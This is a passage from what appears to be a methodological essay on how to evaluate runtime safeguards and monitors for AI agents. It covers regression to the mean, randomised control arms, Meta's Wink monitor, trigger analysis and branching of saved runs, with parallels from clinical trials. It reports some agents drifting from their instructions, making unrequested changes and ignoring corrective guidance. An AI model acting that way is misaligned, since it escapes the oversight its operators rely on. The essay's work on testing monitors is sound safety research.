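| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 84–95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 25.0% | 40.2% | 53–80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 6.7% | 29–57% |

Without any fix, then, 5% to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's drifting runs would come out clean the second time, compared with 43% to 71% of Llama 4 Maverick's. If a patch seemed to cure half the cases, that would be strong evidence for the first model and almost none for the second. (Llama 4 Maverick completed only 27% of the tasks, so it may often have failed to get far enough to overstep.)

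The benchmark contains cases picked for being bad. Cao and colleagues accepted a task automatically only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs, though nearly half the tasks failed the automatic checks and went to human reviewers. Some tasks that rarely cause drift could have passed by chance. But the rates in the table come from later runs, so chance drift in the trial runs doesn't inflate them.

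### Reminders for a student who drifts out of character

A good way to handle regression to the mean is to leave some cases untreated, as Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) did in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They asked language models to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Models tend to drift out of such a character as a conversation goes on. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, divided equally among six conditions, with four models playing the student.

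After every four turns, four language models rated the student on 18 ADHD symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Two conditions sent the student a reminder after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. The reminder was either two sentences telling the model to remember its persona or the full persona description again. Two other conditions used the same texts but sent them only when the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from the conversation's first score. In a fifth, the same trigger prompted another model to write an instruction about the symptoms that had drifted. The sixth condition had no intervention.

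Chance can easily set off a trigger like this one. If a student happens to show unusually many symptoms in the first four turns, later scores will tend to be lower even if the model stays in character. After an alert, an unusually low score will tend to rise again for the same reason. The four raters agreed closely, but they all rated the same few turns, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much the student's behaviour varies by chance between parts of the conversation.

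Leins and colleagues do not mention regression to the mean, but their main comparison guards against it. They compared the rate of decline in each condition with the rate in the untreated condition, rather than comparing scores before and after each alert. They included all 200 conversations in each condition, whether or not the trigger had fired. Chance fluctuations affect treated and untreated conversations alike, so they largely cancel out.

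Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It ended between 10.6 and 13.2 in the four conditions with fixed texts, and at 18.9 in the one with tailored instructions. The untreated conversations started up to 1.3 points higher than the others, so regression to the mean could explain a little of their greater fall, but not the final gaps of 3 to 11 points. From the second rating onward, the short reminder slowed the decline by 22% on the fixed schedule and 27% with the trigger. Repeating the full description slowed it by 35% and 38%, respectively, and the tailored instructions slowed it by 87%.

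That last figure calls for some caution because the same 18 symptoms determined both the instructions and the final score. The student may have learned to display what the raters were looking for without becoming a more faithful character overall.

Waiting for the trigger had no clear advantage over the fixed schedule. Triggered conversations also typically received more interventions, with four or five of the fixed texts compared with three on the schedule.

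A before-and-after comparison would have misled the researchers here in an unusual direction, by making the short reminder look like a failure. When the reminder came on schedule, scores fell by an average of 0.55 points from the rating before it to the rating after it. Over intervals without a reminder, scores in the same conversations fell by 4.77 points, though those intervals include the steep drop at the start, so the contrast exaggerates the benefit. An evaluator has to know how untreated cases change before judging the treated ones.

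### The patients of Camden

A coalition of health-care providers in Camden, New Jersey, ran a programme for people who kept returning to hospital. After a patient went home, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited, arranged appointments and helped with medication and benefits. The programme became famous and other cities copied it, although the early evidence was a before-and-after study of 36 patients and a comparison of 149 patients with similar people outside the programme.

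Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the usual-care group were readmitted. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the programme's estimated effect was an increase of 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 6-point decrease to a 7.6-point increase.

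Among the treated patients alone, the share with a hospital admission was 38 points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. The trial only accepted patients who had been in hospital during the previous six months, in addition to the stay in which they enrolled, so the earlier rate was 100% by design and could only fall, like the failure rate on the 400 rerun tasks. When the researchers instead used the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the rate appeared to have risen by 29 points.

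Some of the decline was real recovery rather than an effect of selection. J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, notes that such programmes often enrol patients while their illnesses are flaring up. These patients get better when the flare-up passes. The trial can't separate this recovery from chance, but it doesn't have to, because both also occurred in the untreated group. Both would also occur in an untreated group of agents, so a trial of a safeguard wouldn't have to separate them either.

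The result doesn't settle whether the programme could help some patients. A later reanalysis, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, linked greater participation to fewer readmissions. But the level of participation wasn't randomised, so patients who took part more may have differed in other ways.

Treatments for extreme cases can also work. *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?* (Finkelstein, 2020) describes a trial in which US health officials sent strongly worded letters to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of an antipsychotic drug. Many would have prescribed less the following year anyway. But the letters reduced overprescribing by 11% relative to a randomised group who got only the standard communications, and regression to the mean can't explain a difference between randomised groups.

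### Choosing on one run and measuring on another

An evaluator without a randomised control group can still avoid much of the problem by selecting cases with one measurement and taking the baseline from another. In the rerun example, the developer could run the 400 failed tasks again before changing anything. The agent would fail half of them, so the baseline for the patched agent is a 50% failure rate, not the original 100%.

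Senn explains when this works. Let X1 be the measurement used for selection, X2 the new baseline and X3 the measurement after treatment. If the treatment does nothing, the expected change from baseline is

E[X3 − X2 | X1 = x] = (ρ13 − ρ12)(x − μ),

where ρ12 is the correlation between the first and second measurements and ρ13 the correlation between the first and third. The regression effect disappears only if the two correlations are equal. Measurements taken close together usually resemble each other more, so ρ12 tends to be larger. If it is 0.8 and ρ13 is 0.6, cases that started 7.6 points above the mean will still appear to improve by 1.5 points.

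This is a small worry for fresh runs of the same task, because each run starts from scratch. The second run should resemble the first no more than the third does, as long as the model, the tools and any live websites stay the same. The worry is serious within a single run, where consecutive steps share a context and often a problem. A second reading taken right after an alert will probably still be high, so some of the later fall will be regression to the mean. A longer untreated period helps. The *Hotspotters Project*, a later trial for patients with problems in several areas of life, plans to observe them for two to eight months before treatment, partly to see how far their use of care falls on its own.

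Averaging several runs before selecting also shrinks the effect. If the correlation between one run and the next is ρ, the average of k runs has a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which replaces ρ in the earlier formula for a single value. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a target reliability of 0.8 to work out how many runs an evaluator needs to compare configurations of an agent. Reaching the same target when comparing tasks would take 10 runs at the lowest correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA, 2 at the highest, and 20 in the rerun example. Even then, the selected tasks will on average move a fifth of the way back to the mean the next time, so averaging works best together with a separate baseline.

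### Does the repair beat another try?

A repair typically gives the agent advice and another attempt, and the attempt alone may be enough to solve the task. An evaluator can measure what the advice adds by comparing the repair with plain retries that use the same number of attempts or cost the same amount. If the agent simply retries each of the 400 failed tasks up to three times, stopping at the first success, it will solve about 84% of them, so a repair routine with three attempts has to solve more than that to show that its advice helps.

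Two studies from 2023 made this comparison well known. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* had models explain and correct their own faulty programs. After accounting for the computation used for repairs, the gains over generating more programs from scratch were often modest and sometimes absent. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* found that a debate between several copies of a model did worse than a majority vote over the same number of answers. It also showed that some earlier successes had relied on the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. For a fair comparison, plain retries need the same help. The 84% above assumes that something, such as a set of tests, can recognise a success.

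The models in those studies are now very old, and today's agents may make much better use of advice. But the comparison is still needed, and it also applies to choosing a repair. Whichever of several repairs scores best in a few trials was probably lucky, so its score will tend to fall when measured again. *Repairs for Whom?* avoids this by estimating each repair's benefit from runs that weren't used to choose it. Its main finding is that a repair chosen using one model's runs can be the wrong one for another model, even the first model's successor. Running the deployed agent a few times with each candidate repair recovered most of the benefit lost by choosing the wrong one.

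If a repair does no better than a retry, the developer may still want to keep the retry, which uses few resources and needs no detector beyond the one that caught the failure. But a retry can't replace a repair when the first attempt has already sent an email or deleted records.

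## What does an untreated control arm reveal?

An untreated control arm is a group of runs, ideally chosen at random, in which the safeguard does not act. It can show how much of the safeguard's apparent success would have happened anyway, just as the Camden patients who got only their usual care did for that programme. Nanda and colleagues measured Meta's monitor, which they named Wink, once without a control arm and twice with one, and the three results look very different.

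### How Wink steps in

To decide what Wink should look for, the researchers read hundreds of runs that Meta's engineers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three kinds. In specification drift, the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes nobody asked for. Reasoning problems are loops in which the agent repeats itself without making progress. Tool-call failures are repeated calls with wrong arguments or to tools that don't exist. A language model found at least one of these problems in 29% of a sample of about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary use.

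When the language model that inspects the run finds one of these problems, it identifies the kind and writes instructions for correcting it. The agent keeps working in the meantime. After each action, the software checks for new instructions and adds any it finds to the agent's context, where the engineer doesn't see them. In one run, an engineer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself. After receiving instructions to call the tool, it did so.

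### Three results for one monitor

A language model judged that the agent recovered in 90.93% of the 5,194 treated runs with one piece of guidance and 79.07% of the 5,360 with several. The combined rate was 84.9%, or 8,961 of 10,554 runs.

When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, only 85.71% of the runs the judge had marked as recovered really had recovered. If that share holds for all the runs with one piece of guidance, the true recovery rate is between 78% and 87%, depending on how many recoveries the judge missed. Wink also didn't cause all of the real recoveries. The researchers noticed that its guidance sometimes arrived too late to matter, and those recoveries still meet the judge's criteria. Late guidance could well be common, since Wink looks at a run only every few steps and the median desktop recovery in ReInBench took two steps.

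The second result comes from shadow mode, in which an organisation checks a model's outputs but nobody acts on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk clinical software because it poses no danger to patients. On its own, shadow mode tests only the detector. Nanda and colleagues turned it into a control arm by randomly assigning live runs to detection alone or detection with guidance. Wink checked the agent every five steps in both groups and found a problem in 18.61% of 3,864 checks without guidance and 15.14% of 4,168 checks with it.

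The third result comes from a 15-day A/B test, a randomised trial on a live product. Wink was on for half of the traffic and off for the other half. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, a drop of 0.22 percentage points, or 4.2% of the rate without Wink. Sessions also used 5.3% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write), and engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. Agents took 4.3% less time, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers don't report whether the agents completed more tasks or wrote better code.

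| Result | What the percentage counts | Runs included | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.93% recovered | Runs | Treated runs with one piece of guidance | None |
| 15.14% against 18.61% | Checks that found a problem | All runs in the shadow-mode test | Detection without guidance |
| 5.07% against 5.29% | Tool calls that failed | All runs in the A/B test | Wink switched off |

Subtracting a figure in one row from a figure in another gives a meaningless number. For instance, 81% of the checks without guidance found no problem, but the difference between that figure and the 91% doesn't measure how much Wink improved behaviour. The 81% includes checks on runs that never went wrong, while the 91% comes entirely from runs that did.

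The two randomised comparisons also measure different outcomes. The A/B test counted every failed tool call, including single failures that the agent fixed at the next step. The shadow-mode test counted problems of all three kinds, so guidance that stopped an agent from editing the wrong files could improve that result without preventing any failed calls.

The shadow-mode test also used Wink's detector both to decide when to intervene and to score the outcome. In treated runs, the record the detector reads can contain Wink's earlier guidance, so the detector might treat a problem as already dealt with. That would lower the rate even if the agent behaved no differently.

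### Thousands of checks, far fewer runs

Nanda and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00003 for the shadow-mode difference. This is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if Wink had no effect. They used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference by its standard error to get z, here about 4.2. A z above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

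The test assumes that all 8,032 checks are independent, but they come from only 1,470 runs, about 5.5 checks per run. Each check covers the whole run so far, so one early mistake can set off several alerts in a row, while a run on an easy task may pass every check. The checks therefore provide less information than the same number of checks on separate runs.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If each run has m checks and the correlation between checks in the same run is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

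1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 5.5 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is about 2.3. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that factor, so z falls to 2.7 and the p-value rises to about 0.007. With ρ = 0.5, the p-value is about 0.02.

Those figures assume that every run has the same number of checks. Some runs have many more than others, which makes the problem worse. Replacing m in the formula with m(1 + c²) accounts for this, where c is the standard deviation of the number of checks per run divided by its mean. If c is 1, a correlation of 0.35 is enough to raise the p-value to 0.05. The paper gives neither the correlation nor the spread of run lengths. The difference still favours Wink, but the evidence is much weaker than one chance in 30,000 suggests.

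The remedy is to treat the run as the unit of analysis. An analyst can shuffle whole runs between the two groups thousands of times and count how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. If the software assigned engineers, rather than runs, to groups, the analyst should shuffle engineers. The A/B test needs the same care because one session can contain many tool calls.

### From all runs to the flagged ones

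The A/B test averages over every run, including the many in which Wink never found anything. Guidance can't have changed those runs, so they dilute the effect. If q is the share of runs that trigger the safeguard, then

average effect over all runs = q × average effect among triggered runs.

A safeguard that adds 10 percentage points to the success rate of one run in ten will add only 1 point overall.

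Companies that test websites face this problem constantly. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes how Microsoft's search engine handled it. A better weather forecast, for instance, affects only people who search for the weather. The software therefore records when people in the control group would have seen the new feature, and analysts compare only the cases where people saw it or would have seen it. Microsoft required this analysis for any feature that affected less than 20% of traffic.

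When nobody has logged the control group's triggers, an analyst can still divide the overall effect by q. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) calls this the standard estimator for such cases. It assumes that the treatment has no effect on cases that don't trigger it. If 30% of sessions in Meta's A/B test received guidance, for example, the overall saving of 5.3% would imply that each of those sessions saved about 18% of an average session's tokens. Sessions that go wrong are probably longer than average, so the saving as a share of their own tokens would be smaller.

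Division is less reliable for ratios such as the tool-call failure rate, because a flagged run may make far more calls than an ordinary one, and guidance can change how many calls it makes. In an example from Deng and Hu, a search engine feature saves one person 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions and another person 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The first person saves an average of 50 milliseconds per session and the second saves 2, so the average over both people is 26. But a common shortcut multiplies the average saving in triggered sessions (60) by the average share of sessions that trigger the feature (30%), which gives 18.

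Dividing by q also leaves in the noise from untriggered cases, but comparing only the triggered cases removes it. According to Deng and colleagues, when 5% of cases trigger the treatment, this comparison cuts the variance of the estimated overall effect about twentyfold, as much as collecting 20 times as much data would.

To find Wink's effect among flagged runs, the evaluator therefore has to run the detector in both groups. For every run with at least one alert, the same judge decides whether the agent recovered in the 15 steps after the first alert. If 85% of the treated runs and 75% of the untreated runs recovered, the effect would be 10 percentage points. Meta's shadow-mode test already recorded alerts in both groups, so it had most of what this comparison needs. If 30% of its 1,470 runs raised an alert, the margin of error would be about 7 or 8 points, which is small enough to tell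 a large effect from none.

The treated and control groups are comparable only at the first alert in each run. After that, guidance may change what the agent does and therefore which alerts follow. Treated runs with two alerts are those where guidance didn't prevent a second problem, and the control group has no equivalent. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states the general assumption that whether a case triggers must not depend on anyone's treatment. Analysts can test this by comparing how many cases trigger in each arm. If a 50–50 split produces 600 flagged runs in one arm and 480 in the other, something has gone wrong, perhaps in the logging.

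The effect among flagged runs also depends heavily on which tasks raise the most alerts. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example in which one group of users is half as large as another. The treatment is triggered for 10% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger one, so triggered users from the larger group outnumber those from the smaller group 10 to 1. An average over all triggered users therefore mostly reflects the larger group. Reporting a safeguard's effect separately for each kind of task would show its effect on tasks that raise few alerts.

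### Randomising at the moment of the alert

An evaluator can also wait until the detector raises an alert and then decide at random whether the safeguard acts. Two trials in Yale's hospital system did this with alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss. When a doctor opened a patient's record, the software checked whether the patient qualified and, if so, randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups. Doctors saw a pop-up alert for patients in one group, while for the other group the software logged the alert without showing it to any doctor.

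In the second trial, the alert asked doctors to reconsider drugs that can affect the kidneys. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of the 2,532 patients with alerts and 55.9% of the 2,528 patients in the control group, so the effect was about 5 percentage points. Without the control group's silent alerts, the hospitals might have credited the pop-up with every decision to stop a drug. The kidney injury got worse, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of cases with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

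The researchers had also planned to compare the trial's patients with earlier ones. Only 16.8% of the earlier patients had one of those bad outcomes. The alert would have looked harmful in that comparison because the trial took place during the COVID pandemic, when patients were sicker.

The same design works for agents. At the first alert in a run, the software randomly decides whether to send the guidance. Either way, it logs the alert, the step, and the guidance it sent or would have sent. It can also randomize again at each later alert, but that requires a different analysis.

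The evaluator should then analyse runs by assignment, which medical researchers call intention to treat. A run assigned to guidance stays in the treated group even if the guidance arrives late or the agent ignores it. (When Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of the runs that didn't recover, the agent had ignored the guidance in 37%.)

Dropping treated runs that recover before the guidance arrives can make useless guidance look harmful. In an invented example, the treated and control groups each have 100 flagged runs, and guidance takes two steps to arrive. In each group, 40 agents recover before then, and 30 of the other 60 recover later. The guidance does nothing, so an analysis by assignment correctly gives a 70% recovery rate in both groups. If an analyst drops the 40 treated runs that recovered early, the treated group's rate becomes 30 out of 60, or 50%, compared with 70% in the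 control group.

Dropping those runs from both groups is legitimate only if the log records when the guidance would have arrived in the untreated runs. The software therefore has to generate guidance for the control group too, then discard it.

Whoever judges the outcomes shouldn't know which group a run belongs to. Wink's judge saw the guidance, which could lead it to mistake an ordinary change of approach for a response to it. Deleting the guidance from the transcript may not hide the group, because agents often acknowledge an instruction in their next message. Outcomes that require little judgment, such as whether the tests pass, are safer. The Yale trials counted deaths, dialysis and changes in blood tests.

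Spillover happens when treating one case affects another. For instance, guidance might lead an agent to fix a project's set-up script, which would also help untreated agents that later work on the project. The control group would then do better than it would have without the safeguard, and the safeguard would look less useful than it is. The Yale researchers worried that doctors would learn from the alerts and apply what they learned to control patients. They found no sign that the alerts' effect shrank over time or among doctors who had already seen more alerts.

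One solution is to randomise whole projects or teams instead of runs, which *Network experimentation at scale* calls cluster randomisation. This usually requires more runs, because runs from the same project tend to be similar. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) still randomised individual patients in the first Yale trial, but increased the sample by 20%, as they report in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. They acknowledge that a larger sample makes a weakened effect easier to detect but doesn't correct the bias.

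### What should the control group get?

Medical researchers have a standard list of five types of control, set out in the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The guideline was written for drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan. The table adds a counterpart for agents to each type.

| Control in a drug trial | Counterpart for an agent | What the comparison can show |
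|---|---|---|
| Placebo | A message with the same form and timing but no useful advice | What the advice itself adds |
| No treatment | A logged alert with no action | The effect of the whole intervention, including the interruption |
| Different doses | Guidance after two, four or six failures | Whether earlier or more frequent guidance works better |
| Another treatment | An existing monitor or a plain retry | Which of the two works better |
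| A group from outside the trial | Last month's runs or a published recovery rate | Very little, unless untreated cases are highly predictable |

Comparing a new safeguard only with an existing one may not show whether either works. If agents recover in 85% of runs with either monitor, both monitors may work well or neither may do anything. The FDA guideline calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one its assay sensitivity. Adding a third group without any monitor would distinguish these possibilities. If that group also recovered in 85% of runs, neither monitor would be helping, whereas a rate of 50% would mean that both were.

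The guideline allows outside comparisons when the effect is dramatic and rapid and almost never happens by itself, as with general anaesthesia. Similarly, if an agent without a password has failed to log in 50 times and succeeds as soon as a person supplies it, no control group is needed to show that the password helped. The effect of a message telling an agent to try something else is much harder to judge, because agents often do that without being told.

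### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

Many developers will object that switching off a safeguard at random allows harm they could have prevented. The FDA guideline supports this objection in the clearest cases, since it says researchers generally shouldn't substitute a placebo for a treatment known to prevent death or irreversible harm. By the same reasoning, nobody should randomly disable a block that reliably stops agents from deleting customers' records.

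For most safeguards, though, nobody yet knows the benefit, and the safeguard may do damage. The alert in the first Yale trial seemed harmless, since it only told doctors what was already in the record. Among all 6,030 patients, it made almost no difference. Of those with alerts, 21.3% got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of the others.

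Wilson and colleagues reviewed every death at those hospitals and found no explanation. They had split the hospitals this way only after seeing the results, and the two hospitals had just 765 patients in the trial, so the finding may be due to chance. Later evidence doesn't suggest that such alerts are generally dangerous. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* and found no reduction in deaths but less worsening of the kidney injury. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported a trial of 2,208 patients in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, in which an alert changed patients' care without improving their outcomes.

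The ethics board excluded the two hospitals from the second Yale trial, so the trial could not test whether the harm there was real. Wilson observed in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (BMJ, 2021) that a hospital might be free to use an alert with no real oversight while researchers could not study it rigorously. A developer who installs a safeguard everywhere but refuses to test it is in a similar position.

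To limit the danger of testing without a safeguard, developers can run the trial in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the environment in which the agent can delete records without hurting anyone. The results may not fully carry over to live systems, because simulated users and data are usually tidier than real ones. On live systems, developers can withhold the safeguard only when little is at stake. For example, an agent left in a loop mostly wastes time and money, so they could withhold guidance for loops while keeping every guardrail against destructive actions on. That trial wouldn't show how well the guardrails work.

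The evaluator could also delay the safeguard, for example by giving the control group the guidance five steps after the alert, so that the agent has a chance to recover unaided. The FDA guideline also describes *early escape*, in which a patient who gets worse leaves the control group and receives treatment. For an agent, the software could end the untreated period as soon as costs pass a limit or the agent tries to change a live database. The evaluator then counts a run that needed rescue as a bad outcome. Both designs mainly measure short-term effects, because few runs stay untreated long enough for a longer comparison.

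A developer can also keep all existing protections in both groups and add the new safeguard to only one. Nobody is worse off than before the trial unless the new safeguard does harm. In Meta's A/B test, for example, engineers in both groups could still correct the agent. Such a trial measures what the safeguard adds to existing practice, which is usually what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

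The objection is stronger if the safeguard is already in use everywhere, because a control group then has to lose it. The developer can keep that group small. With 1,000 alerts, leaving 100 untreated instead of 500 exposes a fifth as many runs but makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as large.

A trial also needs rules for stopping early. In the first Yale trial, an outside board reviewed the results as they came in, and the hospitals had guidelines for ending the trial if the alert appeared to cause harm. However, the one formal interim analysis came before the two hospitals with the higher death rate joined, and the board never reviewed hospitals separately, so no one saw the difference until the end. For agents, an evaluator should set separate stopping limits for tasks where failure would do the most damage.

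## Can one run be continued both with and without the safeguard?

A comparison with a control arm uses separate runs, which differ in many ways besides the safeguard. With an AI agent, an evaluator can make a closer comparison by pausing a run just before the safeguard acts, copying it, and letting the safeguard act in only one copy. Researchers call this branching.

### Saving and copying a run

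Take the coding agent whose tests failed three times before a monitor sent it a message. To find out what the message did, an evaluator would:

1. Stop the run just before the monitor adds the message to the model's input.
2. Save everything the agent has seen so far, along with the state of its environment, including files, databases, running programs and random-number generators.
3. Restore two copies of that state, then add the message to one and nothing to the other.
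4. Let both copies continue with the same model, tools, settings and remaining budget.
5. Score both endings by the same rules.

The two endings determine whether the pair counts as a rescue, a disruption or neither. The copies share the task and all the early steps, so these can't explain a difference between the endings.

*RippleCP* (2026) tests whether a coding agent's work is worth saving at a given moment by splitting the run into two branches, only one of which saves a checkpoint at that moment. The software then crashes both branches at the same later point, and each recovers from its latest checkpoint. The recoveries happen in random order so that a slow server won't always affect the same branch. Saving took about 4 seconds on average and restoring about 10. The checkpoints contain the agent's files and transcript but not running processes or open tool sessions. If the agent had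 started a web server in the background, for example, the restored agent would remember a server that is no longer running.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents on long tasks, includes a template for recording branches, with fields for the saved state, the shared history, the intervention, and whether anybody ran the branch or only estimated its outcome. An estimated outcome is much weaker evidence than a measured one.

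### A second look around the house

Xiao and colleagues used branching to test the refresh, in which an agent looks at its surroundings again. Their agent, the small model Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. They first ran each task undisturbed, then repeated it and, a quarter of the way through, showed the agent what it had seen two actions earlier instead of the current view. For the refresh, the software performed an extra "look" action and added the result to the transcript. The model always chose its most likely next word, so each branch should have only one possible ending.

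| What the agent saw | Rescues | Disruptions | Change in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date view | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points | −2.8 to 16.0 |
| Correct view | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points | −9.4 to 0.9 |

These figures cover 106 tasks. The refresh did 10.4 points better with an out-of-date view than with a correct one (interval 0.0 to 20.8). In another set of 100 tasks, the difference was 4 points (interval −5 to 14). The difference is in the same direction in both sets, but the evidence that a refresh helps more after a faulty observation is not strong.

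The paper also reports results for the 93 tasks that the agent completed when undisturbed. When the agent's view is correct, the branch without a refresh repeats the earlier success, so a refresh can't improve the result but can worsen it. Selecting these tasks therefore makes the refresh look worse than it is, just as rerunning only the failures makes it look better than it is. The figures for all 106 tasks avoid this bias.

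Xiao and colleagues tested whether the refresh helps because it shows the agent the current state. On 67 other tasks, they performed the extra look four actions after the out-of-date view but hid what it revealed. The full refresh rescued ten tasks and disrupted one. The version with hidden content rescued nine, eight of which the full refresh also rescued, and disrupted two. So in most of the rescued tasks, the agent didn't need the new information. It may have already picked up what it needed from the four actions in between.

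It is less clear what did help. Simply asking the agent to reconsider its plan produced a net gain of only one task. The extra action may have interrupted a repetitive pattern, or the changed transcript may have led the model down a different path by luck. But luck alone should produce about as many disruptions as rescues, and there were ten rescues and only one disruption.

### Deciding when to look

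Because a refresh can do harm, Xiao and colleagues built a policy that uses it selectively. They trained three simple statistical models on the branched pairs. One estimates the probability that the agent has received a faulty observation, and the other two estimate its chances of success with and without a refresh. The policy checks these estimates up to three times during a run. It triggers at most one refresh, and only when a fault seems likely and the expected benefit outweighs the risk of disruption, which is given double weight.

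The researchers tested the policy on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions: a correct view, a view one step out of date, a view two steps out of date, and a missing view. Over these 300 episodes, the policy raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of 3.00 percentage points (95% interval 0.67 to 5.67). It turned 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. It did not intervene in any of the 75 episodes with a correct view.

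A simpler trigger, which refreshes whenever a fault seems likely enough, gained 1.67 points. A version adjusted to intervene about as often as the full policy gained 2.00 points, with 6 rescues and no disruptions. The full policy gained 1.33 points more than the first version and 1.00 more than the second, but the intervals for both differences include zero. The experiment supports refreshing selectively over never refreshing, but it doesn't establish that predicting the outcome works better than spotting the fault.

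The gain would also be smaller in ordinary use. Three-quarters of the test episodes had a planted fault, and in those the policy gained 4 points on average. If only one episode in ten had such a fault, the overall gain would be about 0.4 points.

### When are the branches comparable?

The branches should differ only in the safeguard, which can be hard to arrange. Each needs its own copy of anything it can change. If both write to the same database, records created by one agent may interfere with the other's work.

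The branches also need the same time limit. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) branched the runs of simulated robot arms and gave each branch only the time left in the original attempt. Giving each branch a fresh time allowance in a side test changed their assessment of when, or whether, the robot could still have recovered in 29 of 55 failed attempts.

The hardest requirement is restoring the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, showed that a restored copy can be wrong even when it looks perfect. They saved 24 states from a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then continued from each state with a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference between continuations had to come from the environment. The five restored copies of each state always behaved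 identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

The saved states did not record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. The copies restarted the sequence, so their tools failed at different moments than in the original run. When the researchers saved that position too, every difference disappeared. The final score was the same in every case because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so an evaluator who checked only final scores would have missed the problem.

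A comparison between two copies with the same flaw can still be fair, but the copies may not show what would have happened in the original run. That matters when trying to explain why a particular run failed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a *replay certificate*, a measurement of how closely restored runs match a reference run that did not come from the same saved copy. They found no such measurement in the earlier branching studies they reviewed. Their own experiments involve no agent failures, and they haven't yet run a study that meets the standard. Still, the robot researchers' experience supports the idea. All 3,000 of their test replays reproduced the original arm movements exactly, but a stricter test showed that some restored robots received different artificial sensor noise from the originals. The researchers corrected the error and reran the affected branches.

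Some runs can't be copied. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks replayed interventions as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, but notes that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services limit replay. An evaluator can copy a run on a test database, for example, but not one in which a real customer is waiting for an answer. For live systems, the best substitute is usually to randomise whether the safeguard is applied at each alert.

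### Exact replay and repeated sampling

If replay is exact, a saved state always leads to the same ending unless somebody changes something, so continuing from that state once with the safeguard and once without it is enough to measure the safeguard's effect on that run.

Evaluators often can't continue one run both ways when the model runs on another company's servers. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that such a model's output can vary even with random word choice switched off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Some of the strongest models also don't let users switch off random choice. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted model, none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched.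 A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. The test was very small and covered only one hosted service, but it shows why evaluators have to measure repeatability instead of assuming it.

The alternative is repeated sampling. The evaluator continues each saved state several times with the safeguard and several times without it, then compares the success rates. A replay certificate for this kind of study would show that the success rates of restored and original runs differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance. The runs wouldn't have to take identical steps.

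The evaluator should also run some continuations as unedited replays and compare them with each other to see how often endings differ by chance. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success from each of 100 saved states, and a safeguard does nothing. If the evaluator continues each state once with the safeguard and once without it, about 16 pairs will look like rescues (100 × 0.2 × 0.8) and another 16 like disruptions. Two sets of unedited replays would differ just as often, which shows that these apparent rescues and disruptions are only noise. The average effect is still correct because the chance differences cancel out.

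### When is it too late to help?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues branched each robot run at regular intervals instead of only when a monitor raised an alarm. In each branch, the robot either carried on or first performed a fixed manoeuvre of pausing, releasing its grip if necessary and backing away. They ran at least four branches for each option at every point they tested, producing 128,340 branches from 1,562 attempts.

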